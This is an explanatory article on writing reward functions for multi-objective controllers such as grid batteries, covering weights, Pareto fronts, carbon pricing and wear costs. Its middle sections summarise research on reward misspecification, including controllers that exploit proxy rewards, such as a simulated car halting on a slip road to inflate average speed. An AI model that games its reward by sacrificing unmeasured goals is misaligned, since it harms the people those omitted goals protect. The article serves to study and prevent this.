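# Reward specification for controllers with several objectives: accuracy, trade-off weights and stakeholder involvement

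## What does a reward function tell a controller with several objectives?

A controller is a program that repeatedly observes a system and chooses what the system does next. Controllers run batteries, heating systems, reservoirs and power plants. Engineers have long written controllers' rules by hand, and often still do. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, they instead write a reward function, which is a formula that gives each step a numerical score. A training algorithm then tries out ways of running the system, usually in simulation, and adjusts the controller to increase the long-run total of those scores.

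According to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024), a designer who can rate solutions does not have to know the solution, so the controller may outperform any human operator. However, the reward function is the only instruction the controller gets. Roy quotes the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto: "The agent always learns to maximize its reward."

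Most real systems serve more than one purpose. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. Farmers downstream need water in the irrigation season, so it has to be stored over winter and spring. But a fuller lake is more likely to flood the people on its shores, and the power plant has its own requirements. Each of these is an objective, meaning one thing that people want more or less of.

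### The control loop

In a hypothetical example, a company uses a 10 MWh battery connected to the grid to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The company wants revenue, low emissions and little wear on the battery. Emissions depend on when the battery charges, because the electricity may come from a gas plant at one hour and from wind at another. Each charge and discharge also wears the battery, slightly reducing its capacity.

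The controller repeats the same steps every hour. It observes the state of the system, such as 5 MWh in store at three in the morning and a price of 30 euros per MWh, and chooses an action, such as buying 2 MWh. An hour later it observes the next state, with 7 MWh in store and a new price, and the reward function scores the hour. The action determines how much energy is in store, while the new price is left to chance. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, and not on earlier history, the set-up is called a Markov decision process.

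In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) used real data to simulate a battery in a small local grid. The controller observes the battery's charge and temperature, estimates of local demand and generation, the buying and selling prices, and the time of day and year. It then chooses a number between 0 and 1. When the local grid has a surplus, this number is the share sent to the battery instead of the market; when there is a shortfall, it is the share drawn from the battery.

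A controller's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A policy can be as crude as "charge below 40 euros, sell above 100", or it can be a neural network with many thousands of adjustable numbers. Training changes the policy but not the reward function.

### Adding up the rewards

Judged on cash in that single hour, buying electricity at three in the morning is a mistake, since it costs 60 euros. It pays off only if the controller sells the same 2 MWh at six in the evening for 120 euros each. What the controller should maximise is therefore the return, the total of the rewards over time, usually with a discount on later ones:

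$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per hour, the evening sale, fifteen hours away, counts for 86% of its 240 euros. Discounting therefore reduces the trade's value in the small hours from 180 euros to about 146. Nobody knows the evening price in advance, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes.

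The discount factor determines how far ahead a controller looks. Roy's rule of thumb is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so a discount factor of 0.99 gives 100 steps, or about four days for a controller that acts hourly. Battery wear takes much longer to matter. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Degradation-aware Market Participation of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (Holtorf and Shin, 2026) explains that a grid battery earns money within minutes or hours of a decision, while the cost of the resulting degradation appears over years. An hourly controller would need a discount factor of about 0.99999 to look ten years ahead, and reinforcement learning works poorly with delays that long.

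A controller that looked that far ahead would need no separate term for wear, because a dead battery earns nothing. Holtorf and Shin use this by counting only market revenue, summed until the battery's end of life, so that the penalty for hard use is the future revenue it loses. On historical market data, their method earned at least 10% more than the benchmark strategies. Part of the difficulty is that caution also loses revenue. They cite figures showing that two-hour batteries in Texas and Australia made nearly half their revenue on the best tenth of days, so a battery that rests on those days forgoes a large share of its income. With a four-day horizon, the designer has to add a term for wear to the reward. Emissions never show up in revenue, however long the horizon, unless somebody charges the owner for them.

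Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the discount factor is the designer's choice, not a property of the system. The designer also chooses to maximise a discounted total, when a plain total or an average could be used instead. Setting the discount factor to 0.99 therefore already trades present rewards against future ones, before the designer has considered an objective such as emissions.

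### One number or several

The designer usually combines the objectives into a single reward number before training starts. In the microgrid of Salaorni and colleagues, the reward is the sum of trading profit, a negative term for battery degradation, and a penalty, multiplied by an adjustable factor, for actions that the hardware cannot carry out. The reward for their dam has five terms: one each for meeting demand, avoiding overflow and avoiding shortage, and two penalties with their own factors.

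The alternative is to keep the objectives apart. The reward is then a vector, a list with one number per objective, and so is the return: so many euros, so many tonnes of carbon dioxide, so many units of wear. Suppose that training has produced three policies for the invented battery, with these average results per day:

| Policy | Revenue (euros) | Wear (units) | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cycling | 1,000 | 10 | equal |
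| Middle | 400 | 6 | equal |
| Gentle | 0 | 0 | equal |

Equal emissions keep the comparison to two objectives. A unit of wear stands for a small fixed loss of capacity through use. (Real batteries also age while idle; the table leaves that out, since no policy can prevent it.)

Policies can always be ranked by a single number, but often not by a vector. Hard cycling earns 600 euros more than the middle policy but causes 4 more units of wear. One policy is clearly better than another, or dominates it, if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A fourth policy that earned 300 euros at 7 units of wear would be worse than the middle policy on both objectives, so nobody who cared about them would want it. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front, which includes all three policies in the table.

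The Pareto front rules out bad policies but gives no way to choose among those that remain. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) say in *It's a matter of timescale* that somebody has to supply a utility function, a rule that turns the results on all objectives into one score, and decide at what point to apply it.

### Weights and utility functions

The simplest utility function is a weighted sum: multiply each objective by a weight and add. A weight says how much one unit of an objective counts against the others. If a euro of revenue counts as 1 and a unit of wear costs $w$ euros, the battery's daily score is

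$$u = \text{revenue} - w \times \text{wear}$$

At $w = 50$ hard cycling scores 500, the middle policy 100 and the gentle one 0. At $w = 120$ the scores are −200, −320 and 0, and the best thing to do with the battery is to leave it alone. The switch comes at 100 euros. Everything physical about the battery is the same in both cases. (The middle policy does not win at any value of $w$, an instance of a general limit of weighted sums.)

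Hayes and colleagues scale the weights to add up to 1, which changes nothing because only the ratios between them matter. The objectives' units matter much more. *Carbon, Cost and Capacity* (2025), a study of electric-bus charging, combines carbon dioxide emissions with a measure of how evenly the buses draw power. Because one objective is in kilowatts and the other in emissions, equal weights do not give them equal consideration, according to the study. Its remedy was to solve the problem with both weights set to 1, look at the resulting charging pattern, and adjust the weights.

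A utility function does not have to be a weighted sum. For example, an owner may mind the tenth unit of wear in a day far more than the first. Mertens and colleagues show that the best policy can then depend on whether the function is applied to each step, each complete run or the long-run average. With a weighted sum, the best policy is the same in all three cases.

Researchers disagree about whether a reward needs to be a vector. The case for a single number goes back to the reward hypothesis, roughly that every goal comes down to maximising a reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this hypothesis among the field's unexamined assumptions. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that one number per step can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that methods with several objectives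 are special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) is a direct reply to them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that a suitable single-number reward exists if the goals can be expressed rationally, as defined by a set of axioms. It also reports results by others that some problems with several objectives cannot be reduced to one number.

These positions are closer than the titles suggest. The single number is guaranteed to exist only if preferences satisfy the axioms. Either way, the theorem is of limited help to a battery owner because it does not supply the number, and someone still has to find out whether a unit of wear costs 50 euros or 120.

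Hayes and colleagues object mostly on practical grounds like these. An engineer usually guesses some rewards and penalties, trains the controller, checks its behaviour, and adjusts the numbers until the result seems acceptable. The engineer sees only the few policies those guesses produce, and may miss a much better one. Their evidence is two studies on engaging a wet clutch, where the aim is to be both fast and smooth. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found some policies that were better than the first study's. Two studies do not prove that this happens often, but it is plausible because outcomes do not change in proportion to the weights. For example, an engineer who doubles the reward for power output should not expect twice the power.

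A single score also makes it hard to explain a controller's decisions afterwards. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that smashed a vase. With a single score, the robot can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, a trade-off people can debate.

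### Controllers that plan ahead

Many industrial controllers, such as those using model predictive control, do not learn by trial and error. At each step, a model predictive controller uses a mathematical model of the system to forecast where different sequences of actions would lead over a limited period. It picks the sequence with the lowest total cost, where cost is reward with the sign reversed. It carries out only the first action, then observes the new state and plans again. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) treats model predictive control and reinforcement learning as ways of solving the same decision problem.

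Traditionally that cost measured the distance from a target, such as a set temperature. In the newer economic variant it is something people pay for directly: money, energy, time or lost yield. The questions about reward functions then return one by one. The length of the plan does the work of the discount factor, and a final term, the terminal cost, has to stand in for everything after the plan ends. A battery that planned one day ahead, with nothing but revenue in its cost and no terminal term, would treat wear as free. (The controller of Holtorf and Shin is of this planning type. It looks one step ahead and takes the worth of the battery's remaining life from a calculation made beforehand.)

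The cost function in *Deep Koopman Economic Model Predictive Control of a Pasteurisation Unit* (2025) adds up heating energy at the electricity tariff, spoiled product at its price, and a penalty on abrupt input changes, which wear out the actuators. The tariff and the product price come from a bill or a price list, but the designer must still choose the weight of the penalty. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Generic Urban Air Mobility* (2026) considers an aircraft that has to follow its course, limit its use of the controls and keep its passengers comfortable. It cautions that one combined cost may not capture the conflict between these objectives, and suggests computing the Pareto front so that designers can see the options before they choose.

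### Whose objectives?

A stakeholder is anyone who runs, pays for, works with or is affected by the system. The hypothetical battery has at least three groups of stakeholders. The owner collects the revenue and will eventually pay for a replacement. The maintenance team deals with worn cells and the faults that come with them. The neighbours live beside the site and breathe the same air as everyone else, but get none of the revenue. If the owner values a unit of wear at 50 euros and the maintenance team values it at 120, they want opposite policies, and the controller can follow only one.

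By default, the engineer who writes a single-number reward decides how to trade off the objectives. Hayes and colleagues argue that this engineer is making assumptions about what the real decision makers want (for a reservoir, perhaps a government) and guessing how the controller will respond. They think engineers should not carry that responsibility where the decision matters, and would have them compute a set of good policies from which a council or government can choose. This gives the choice of weights to the right people, but the engineer still decides which objectives to compare the policies on. If noise is not one of them, a council cannot choose a quieter battery.

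Writing a reward for the battery thus involves three tasks: including everything that matters, weighing the parts against each other, and deciding who has a say in both. The first is necessary because the controller will sacrifice whatever the formula omits. The tasks are hard to do strictly in that order. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller for part of a city, with pollution as one of its objectives. After training, someone sees on a map of the results that the air around a school is relatively bad. Changing the weight on total pollution might not fix this, so the designers have to split the objective in two, one for the whole area and one for places such as schools and hospitals, and then weigh everything again.

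## What goes wrong when the reward omits part of the problem?

If the company trains its battery controller on revenue alone, the controller will learn hard cycling out of the three policies in the table above, because the reward doesn't penalize that policy's 10 units of wear. If each unit of wear costs 120 euros, the policy loses 200 euros a day.

### Three kinds of error

A controller can look better than it is when its reward omits something people care about, such as battery wear. *Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* (2025) scheduled the charging of building batteries and electric cars. When the cost of battery degradation was left out of the calculation, operating costs came out 34% lower in summer and 32% lower in winter. The study calls this gain unrealistic because the batteries still wear out. It also warns that car owners may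 withdraw from the scheme if the controller charges and discharges their cars too often.

A reward can also include an objective but measure it with a poor proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Suppose the company's reward penalises wear by the megawatt-hour moved through the battery. According to *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026), high charging rates, extreme temperatures and long periods at a high level of charge all speed up ageing. A controller that fills the battery at full power after midnight and keeps it full until the evening peak therefore does more damage than one that charges gently in the afternoon, but receives the same penalty for moving the same amount of energy. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a similar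 proxy, which covers wear from cycling but not ageing at rest or the effects of temperature and charging rate.

If a weight is wrong, the reward includes the right quantity but multiplies it by the wrong number, such as 50 euros for a unit of wear that costs 120. The controller then cycles the battery hard, as it would if the reward had no term for wear, but the two errors need different repairs. When the term is missing, raising the price per megawatt-hour would make the controller trade less but give it no reason to charge gently.

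### Why an omitted objective falls to its minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a general model of omission. People care about $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and their utility $U(s)$ rises with each one. (Bad things enter in reverse, so wear becomes remaining battery life.) The machine maximises a proxy utility function $\tilde{U}$, which mentions only $J$ of the $L$ attributes and rises with each of those. The attributes compete for resources, so a state of the world is feasible only if

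$$C(s) \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad s_i \ge b_i \ \text{for every } i$$

Here $C$ is in effect the resources used minus the resources available, and it increases with every attribute. The number $b_i$ is the lowest value attribute $i$ can take.

Their Theorem 1 states that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor in that state. The proof is by contradiction. If the machine had settled while an omitted attribute was still above its floor, lowering that attribute a little would free some resources. The machine could use them to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy score, so it could not have settled.

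The proof holds regardless of how much people value the omitted attribute. It requires only that the controller can sacrifice some of that attribute to gain more of one the reward includes. A battery controller can make this trade every day by using up battery life for immediate revenue.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the minimum for each attribute is zero, a system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 for each and zero for the others, a total of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose, levelled off and then fell, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

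### When people are sure to lose

Theorem 1 does not establish whether people end up worse off, because they may gain more from the mentioned attributes than they lose on the others. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which a loss is guaranteed. For every level of utility $u$, the set of states that are possible under $C$ (ignoring the floors) and worth at least $u$ must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. If this condition holds, any incomplete proxy can take people below any level of utility, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. If it does not hold, some incomplete proxy does not have this effect.

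The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. As the machine puts more resources into the attributes its reward mentions, each further unit adds less value, while the omitted attributes keep getting worse. The total loss depends on how bad they can get. A battery can only lose the life it has left, so omitting wear costs at most about the price of a new battery and the income lost while waiting for it. A reservoir controller whose reward omits floods can cause much greater losses.

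Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two attributes, $x$ and $y$, with utility $x + y$, the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and floors of zero. The proxy includes only $x$, so optimisation ends at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at $(3, 3)$, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at $(2, 2)$. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Compactness also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies can do harm in such a world.

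He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Given Theorem 1, it follows that optimising the proxy to the end makes people worse off. This condition is easier to check than compactness. The battery's owner can ask whether a worn-out battery would be worse than the present situation, however much it had earned by then. If so, a reward that omits wear will eventually do harm. Both versions of the result describe where optimisation ends, not how fast it gets there.

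### Remedies and their limits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, as one remedy, preventing the machine from changing any attribute that its reward omits. Every gain on the proxy reward is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. They concede that it is hard to hold a large set of unlisted attributes constant. For example, a controller could obey a ban on extra wear only if somebody had thought of wear beforehand.

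Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals people look at the state of the world and either issue a new proxy or switch the machine off. (The traffic designers imagined by Hayes and colleagues, who split their pollution objective after seeing the air around a school, were doing this.) Without further assumptions it guarantees nothing, because the machine might ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts. The result is better if the machine wastes nothing, so that it lowers unmentioned attributes only in order to raise mentioned ones. Designers should then mention the attributes with the highest sensitivity, defined as

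$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

This is the utility gained from a little more of attribute $i$, relative to the resources it takes. Small changes are then sure to be improvements, so long as people update the proxy before the machine has moved far. Combining the two remedies makes the process converge on the best feasible state, if each proxy mentions the most and least sensitive attributes and everything else stays fixed.

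Neth objects that designers would have to measure the sensitivity of every attribute, when they use proxies because they cannot measure everything. He suggests a more modest rule, under which designers stop when things are getting worse overall and then look for a better proxy. This only requires people to notice the direction of change. With a battery, they may notice even that late, since the damage from hard use takes years to appear.

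### Right attributes, wrong trade-offs

A reward can mention everything that matters and still be unsafe. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) suppose that designers can guarantee that an agent's values are close to people's, but not that they are identical. They call the agent's values catastrophic at a level $\eta$ if, whatever method of optimisation the agent uses, the expected value to people ends up at or below $\eta$ as the agent's power to optimise grows without limit.

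The simplest case is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People rate the four possible outcomes from 0.9 (both trains go straight on) down to 0 (a crash). An agent that shares three of these ratings but gives the crash a 1 will cause the crash. If the number of states is finite and people rate none of them as perfect, one disagreement in the wrong place is always enough to cause such a failure. In a continuous world, even a very strict test of how closely the agent's values match people's can't rule out catastrophic values, because the two may differ only in a narrow spike around the worst state.

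The case closest to a designer's problem extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to an agent that cares about all the right attributes and wants more of each, as people do, but trades them off at different rates. If the attributes cannot grow without limit, values catastrophic at level $\eta$ exist exactly when some point on the Pareto front is worth $\eta$ or less to people (Theorem 6.1). For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

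If wear costs 120 euros a unit, the invented battery's middle policy loses 320 euros a day, the worst result on its Pareto front. The theorem implies that some utility function that rises with revenue and falls with wear still ranks this policy highest. No weighted sum does, so a company that uses a weighted sum with the wrong weight loses at most 200 euros a day, the loss from hard cycling. More generally, the worst point on the front shows the largest loss a wrong trade-off can cause. If everybody can accept that point, the exact weights matter less.

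Cross and colleagues prove only that such values exist, and don't show that training is likely to produce them. They also say that the catastrophic function they construct in their proof for continuous worlds is not a natural one. They recommend limiting how hard a machine optimises. One candidate is the quantiliser, which selects from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always choosing the best one.

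### Experiments with faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine faulty rewards, or proxies, in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained controllers on the proxies and scored the results on what they had defined as the true reward. The proxies were classified by whether they gave an objective the wrong weight, used the wrong concept, or had the wrong scope, meaning that they measured the right thing over only part of the area or period. The researchers then increased the number of adjustable parameters in the neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

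| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Kind | Did the true score fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | Weight | No | No |
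| COVID-19 | No political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, and wrong concepts or scopes in four out of five. Nine hand-made examples cannot establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a wrong weight still leaves the objective in the reward. (The missing political cost, which counts here as a wrong concept, is an omitted objective in the terms used above.)

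In the clearest case, the motorway merge, the true aim was a short commute and the proxy was average speed. Controllers with small networks let their car join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Controllers with larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the stopped car made the average commute much longer.

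This change came abruptly at a certain network size, as it did in three other cases. Below that size the proxy looked adequate, and the trend showed no sign of the coming change. Finer control of the car's acceleration also lowered the true score in traffic. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true score and then lowered it, although that proxy had seemed harmless when only network size varied. A company that upgrades its controller therefore cannot assume the new one will behave well under the same reward because the old one did.

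A proxy can fail even when it usually rises and falls with the true reward. Pan and colleagues compared the two over 30 runs of each controller and found positive correlations in most cases, including some that went wrong. The correlation was weaker after training than near its start. Training moves a controller towards situations that score well on the proxy, where the proxy and the true reward may not agree.

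These results all come from simulations in which the researchers deliberately introduced the faults and also chose the "true" reward. In the insulin case, the larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the safer treatment cost more. That is a failure for a patient on a tight budget, but a doctor might consider it a success.

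### Errors in buildings and vehicles

Recent papers on physical control describe similar errors, often ones that the designers noticed and corrected. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) compares two rewards for an electric vehicle. The simpler one penalises acceleration in either direction as a stand-in for energy use. But electric vehicles recover energy when they brake, so this proxy discourages behaviour that saves energy. It also duplicates a penalty already in the reward, which in one phase of training raised the weight from the intended 0.15 to 0.45. The other reward measures the net power drawn from the battery and gives credit for braking.

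In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) designed a controller for a hotel's cooling valves. Its reward includes penalties for discomfort and for using too much energy. They set the bonus for using less energy than the target to zero, because otherwise the controller could earn reward by keeping a valve closed even as comfort fell sharply. The discomfort penalty reaches its maximum when a room is 2 °C off target, so it does not increase if the room gets hotter still. So far the controller has only given advice for 104 units, and nobody carries out that advice, so its effect on guests is unknown.

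A weak proxy can be safe if other terms in the reward penalize the ways of exploiting it. In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026), the reward charges a heat-pump controller 0.0133 euros for wear each time the compressor starts. The controller could avoid this charge by never running the compressor or by never turning it off. But the reward also counts discomfort and the electricity bill, so a cold house or needless heating would reduce the reward by more than the avoided wear charge.

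### Which omissions are harmless?

Every reward omits something. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) considers four objectives for a factory's energy supply: security of supply, energy efficiency, wear and carbon dioxide emissions. Many other things matter to the people in the factory, but the reward can safely omit most of them. Theorem 1 depends on trades, so an omission does no harm if the controller gains nothing from it. For example, a reward for a battery controller can omit the paint on the battery's container, because the controller cannot earn more money by neglecting it.

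Some omissions are deliberate. The reward in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026), a study of heating and cooling, counts comfort only while people are in the building. This suits an office but not a museum whose paintings need a steady temperature. Something outside the reward may also protect the missing objective. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a ventilation controller whose reward covers only temperature. A separate rule overrides any action that would push indoor carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million, regardless of what the controller has learned.

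An error is also harmless if correcting it would not change the best policy. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching example, a program should avoid pits but is wrongly rewarded for falling into one. If that reward is below 7.774, the best policy is still to avoid the pits. When it was 20, the program learned to head for the nearest pit in all ten training runs. The battery has a similar threshold at 100 euros per unit of wear. If wear actually costs 90 euros per unit, hard cycling is still the best policy, and a reward that omits wear leads to the same choice.

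When an omission does cause a loss, Neth would compare that loss with the cost of avoiding it. If measuring the missing objective costs more than the better policy would gain, the designer should leave it out. The designer has to repeat this comparison when conditions change. If electricity prices become steadier and hard cycling earns 700 euros a day instead of 1,000, a company that ignores wear at 90 euros a unit will lose 200 euros a day with the same reward that worked well before.

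## How are revenue, emissions and wear put on one scale?

The usual scale is money. Revenue is already in euros, carbon dioxide has a price in some markets, and a worn-out battery costs a known sum to replace. In one example cycle, the invented battery charges at night, when electricity costs 40 euros per MWh, and delivers 1 MWh in the evening for 90 euros. It returns 90% of the electricity it takes in.

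### Revenue

To deliver 1 MWh, the battery has to buy 1/0.9 = 1.11 MWh, which costs 44.4 euros. The cycle therefore earns 45.6 euros, less than the 50-euro difference between the two prices. Such losses were left out of the trade described at the start, in which the battery bought 2 MWh at 30 euros per MWh and sold it at 120. Including them reduces the earnings from 180 euros to 156.

Many owners also pay more for electricity than they receive for it. The home energy controller in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) uses two prices, so the cost of a step is

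$$C_{\text{grid}} = (r_b\,[P]_+ - r_s\,[-P]_+)\,\Delta t$$

Here $P$ is the power drawn from the grid, $r_b$ the buying price, $r_s$ the selling price and $\Delta t$ the length of the step. The notation $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Network fees and taxes on purchases belong in $r_b$. A fee of 5 euros per MWh would cost the owner 5.6 euros in the invented cycle, because the owner also pays it on the electricity lost.

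Penalties need more care because only some are actual payments. Werner and Kumar (2023), in *Multi-market Energy Optimization with Renewables via Reinforcement Learning*, consider a plant that divides its output between a long-term contract and the real-time market. Such contracts often carry penalties for non-delivery, which should be deducted from revenue at the amount in the contract. The microgrid of Salaorni and colleagues has a different kind of penalty, for actions the hardware cannot carry out. This penalty helps training, but since nobody pays it, the designer should leave it out when reporting what the battery earned.

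Selling in one market can also limit what the battery may sell in another. *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 36 MW battery storing 3 MWh, enough for five minutes at full power. If it offers 1 MW of reserve (capacity kept ready in case the grid needs it), the rules require it to be able to sustain its whole commitment for an hour, which leaves only 2 MW for ordinary sales. A reward that added the reserve fee to sales at full power would count money the battery cannot earn.

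### Emissions

Charging makes some power station produce more, and discharging lets another produce less. Suppose the extra electricity at night causes 0.40 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, and the electricity displaced in the evening would have caused 0.35. The cycle then adds

$$1.11 \times 0.40 - 1 \times 0.35 = 0.094 \text{ tonnes}$$

At 80 euros a tonne, this costs 7.6 euros, which leaves 38.0 euros. Because of its losses, the battery would raise emissions even if the same power station ran at both times, since the station would have to generate 1.11 MWh to replace 1 MWh.

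Both figures are marginal intensities, meaning the emissions caused or avoided by one more MWh of demand. Grid operators more often publish the average intensity, which is total emissions divided by total generation. A battery cycle can raise emissions by the marginal measure and lower them by the average one. For example, if wind and nuclear plants supply most of the electricity at night, the average might be 0.15 tonnes per MWh then and 0.30 in the evening. With these averages the cycle seems to save 0.13 tonnes, and the reward would add 10.7 euros instead of subtracting 7.6. But the wind and nuclear plants would have produced just as much without the battery, so a fossil plant supplied the extra electricity to charge it.

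Average emission rates suit a company's annual emissions report because they add up to the grid's total. A controller's reward concerns the change that an action causes, so it needs the marginal rate. Nobody can observe which power stations would have run without the action, so analysts have to estimate this, for instance from how power stations responded to past changes in demand. The estimate covers only existing power stations, but a large fleet of batteries may also influence which ones companies build next.

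A controller that runs its own engines can measure emissions more directly, though not always from fuel use. *Equivalent Consumption Minimization Strategy for Full-Electric Ship Energy Management with Multiple Objectives* (Löffler, Geertsma and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller designed for a yacht with four diesel generators and batteries. The yacht's carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to the fuel burned, but its nitrogen oxide emissions depend on how the engines run, so the designers needed a separate map of nitrogen oxide emissions at each engine speed and power, based on measurements.

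### Which carbon price?

A market carbon price is what a company pays for a permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. In the EU it ranged between about 60 and 90 euros in 2025. The price reflects supply and demand for permits, not the damage a tonne does. CRU Group's *Stable prices as upward trend offsets strong wind forecasts* (2026) lists wind forecasts and recovering nuclear output among the factors holding the price down that September. More wind lowers the price because power stations need fewer permits, but it doesn't change the harm done by each tonne emitted.

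Politics also affects the permit price. According to Argus Media's *Carbon* (2026), the European Commission's review of the permit system was a key driver of the market in the months before July. In November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported on a leaked compromise meant to shield industry from rising carbon costs. A controller whose reward uses the market price would run the battery differently after such news.

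The alternative is the social cost of carbon, an estimate in money of all the future damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put it at 190 dollars for a tonne emitted in 2020, discounting future damage at 2% a year. At 2.5% the estimate was 120 dollars, and at 1.5% it was 340, so it depends heavily on how much weight the agency gives to later generations. In January 2025 a presidential order disbanded the US government's working group on the subject and withdrew its estimates, so neither kind of price gives a designer a stable official number.

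The choice also depends on whether the electricity price already includes carbon. Power stations in the EU have to buy carbon permits and pass the cost on, so a battery owner there who subtracted 7.6 euros for emissions, valued at the permit price, would count the same carbon twice. To count the full damage, the owner need only subtract the amount by which the social cost of carbon exceeds the permit price. The invented cycle assumes a grid where power stations pay nothing for carbon, so the full deduction applies.

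### Wear depends on the depth of each cycle

Xu and colleagues cite tests in which a small lithium-ion cell lasted more than 50,000 cycles at 10% depth but only 500 at 100%. Over its life, the cell moved 35 kWh in the shallow cycles or 3.5 kWh in the full ones. Moving a kilowatt-hour can therefore cause ten times as much wear in full cycles as in 10% cycles.

For the cells in their own simulation, Xu and colleagues used the formula

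$$\Phi(\delta) = 0.000524\,\delta^{2.03}$$

where $\delta$ is the depth of a cycle, from 0 to 1, and $\Phi$ is the share of the battery's life that it uses up. Doubling the depth moves twice the energy but causes about four times the wear.

The price of wear is the fraction of the battery's life used multiplied by the cost of replacing the battery. If the company would pay 100,000 euros per MWh, replacing its 10 MWh battery would cost a million euros. (Xu and colleagues assumed 300,000 dollars per MWh in 2017.) A cycle at 80% depth delivers 8 MWh and uses about one three-thousandth of the battery's life, worth 333 euros, or 42 euros per MWh delivered. Rounded to 40 euros, this cost turns the invented cycle's profit of 38.0 euros into a loss of 2.0 euros.

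### Rainflow counting

A battery that follows the market stops, reverses and starts again many times a day, so somebody has to decide what counts as a cycle. The standard method is rainflow counting, which engineers also use to estimate fatigue in materials under repeated load. It works on the turning points, the charge levels at which the battery switches between charging and discharging:

1. Take the first four turning points and calculate the three swings between them.
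2. If the middle swing is no larger than either of its neighbours, record it as a full cycle of that depth and delete its two turning points.
3. Otherwise, move along by one point and try again.
4. Repeat until no full cycles are left. Each remaining swing is a half cycle.

Suppose the invented battery charges from 20% to 90%, discharges to 50%, recharges to 70% and finally discharges to 20%. The first four points (20, 90, 50, 70) give swings of 70, 40 and 20. The middle swing is larger than the last, so there is no full cycle yet. Moving along one point gives 90, 50, 70 and 20, with swings of 40, 20 and 50. The middle swing is now the smallest, so it counts as a full cycle of 20% depth. Deleting 50 and 70 leaves 20, 90, 20, which is a charging half cycle and a discharging half cycle, each 70% deep.

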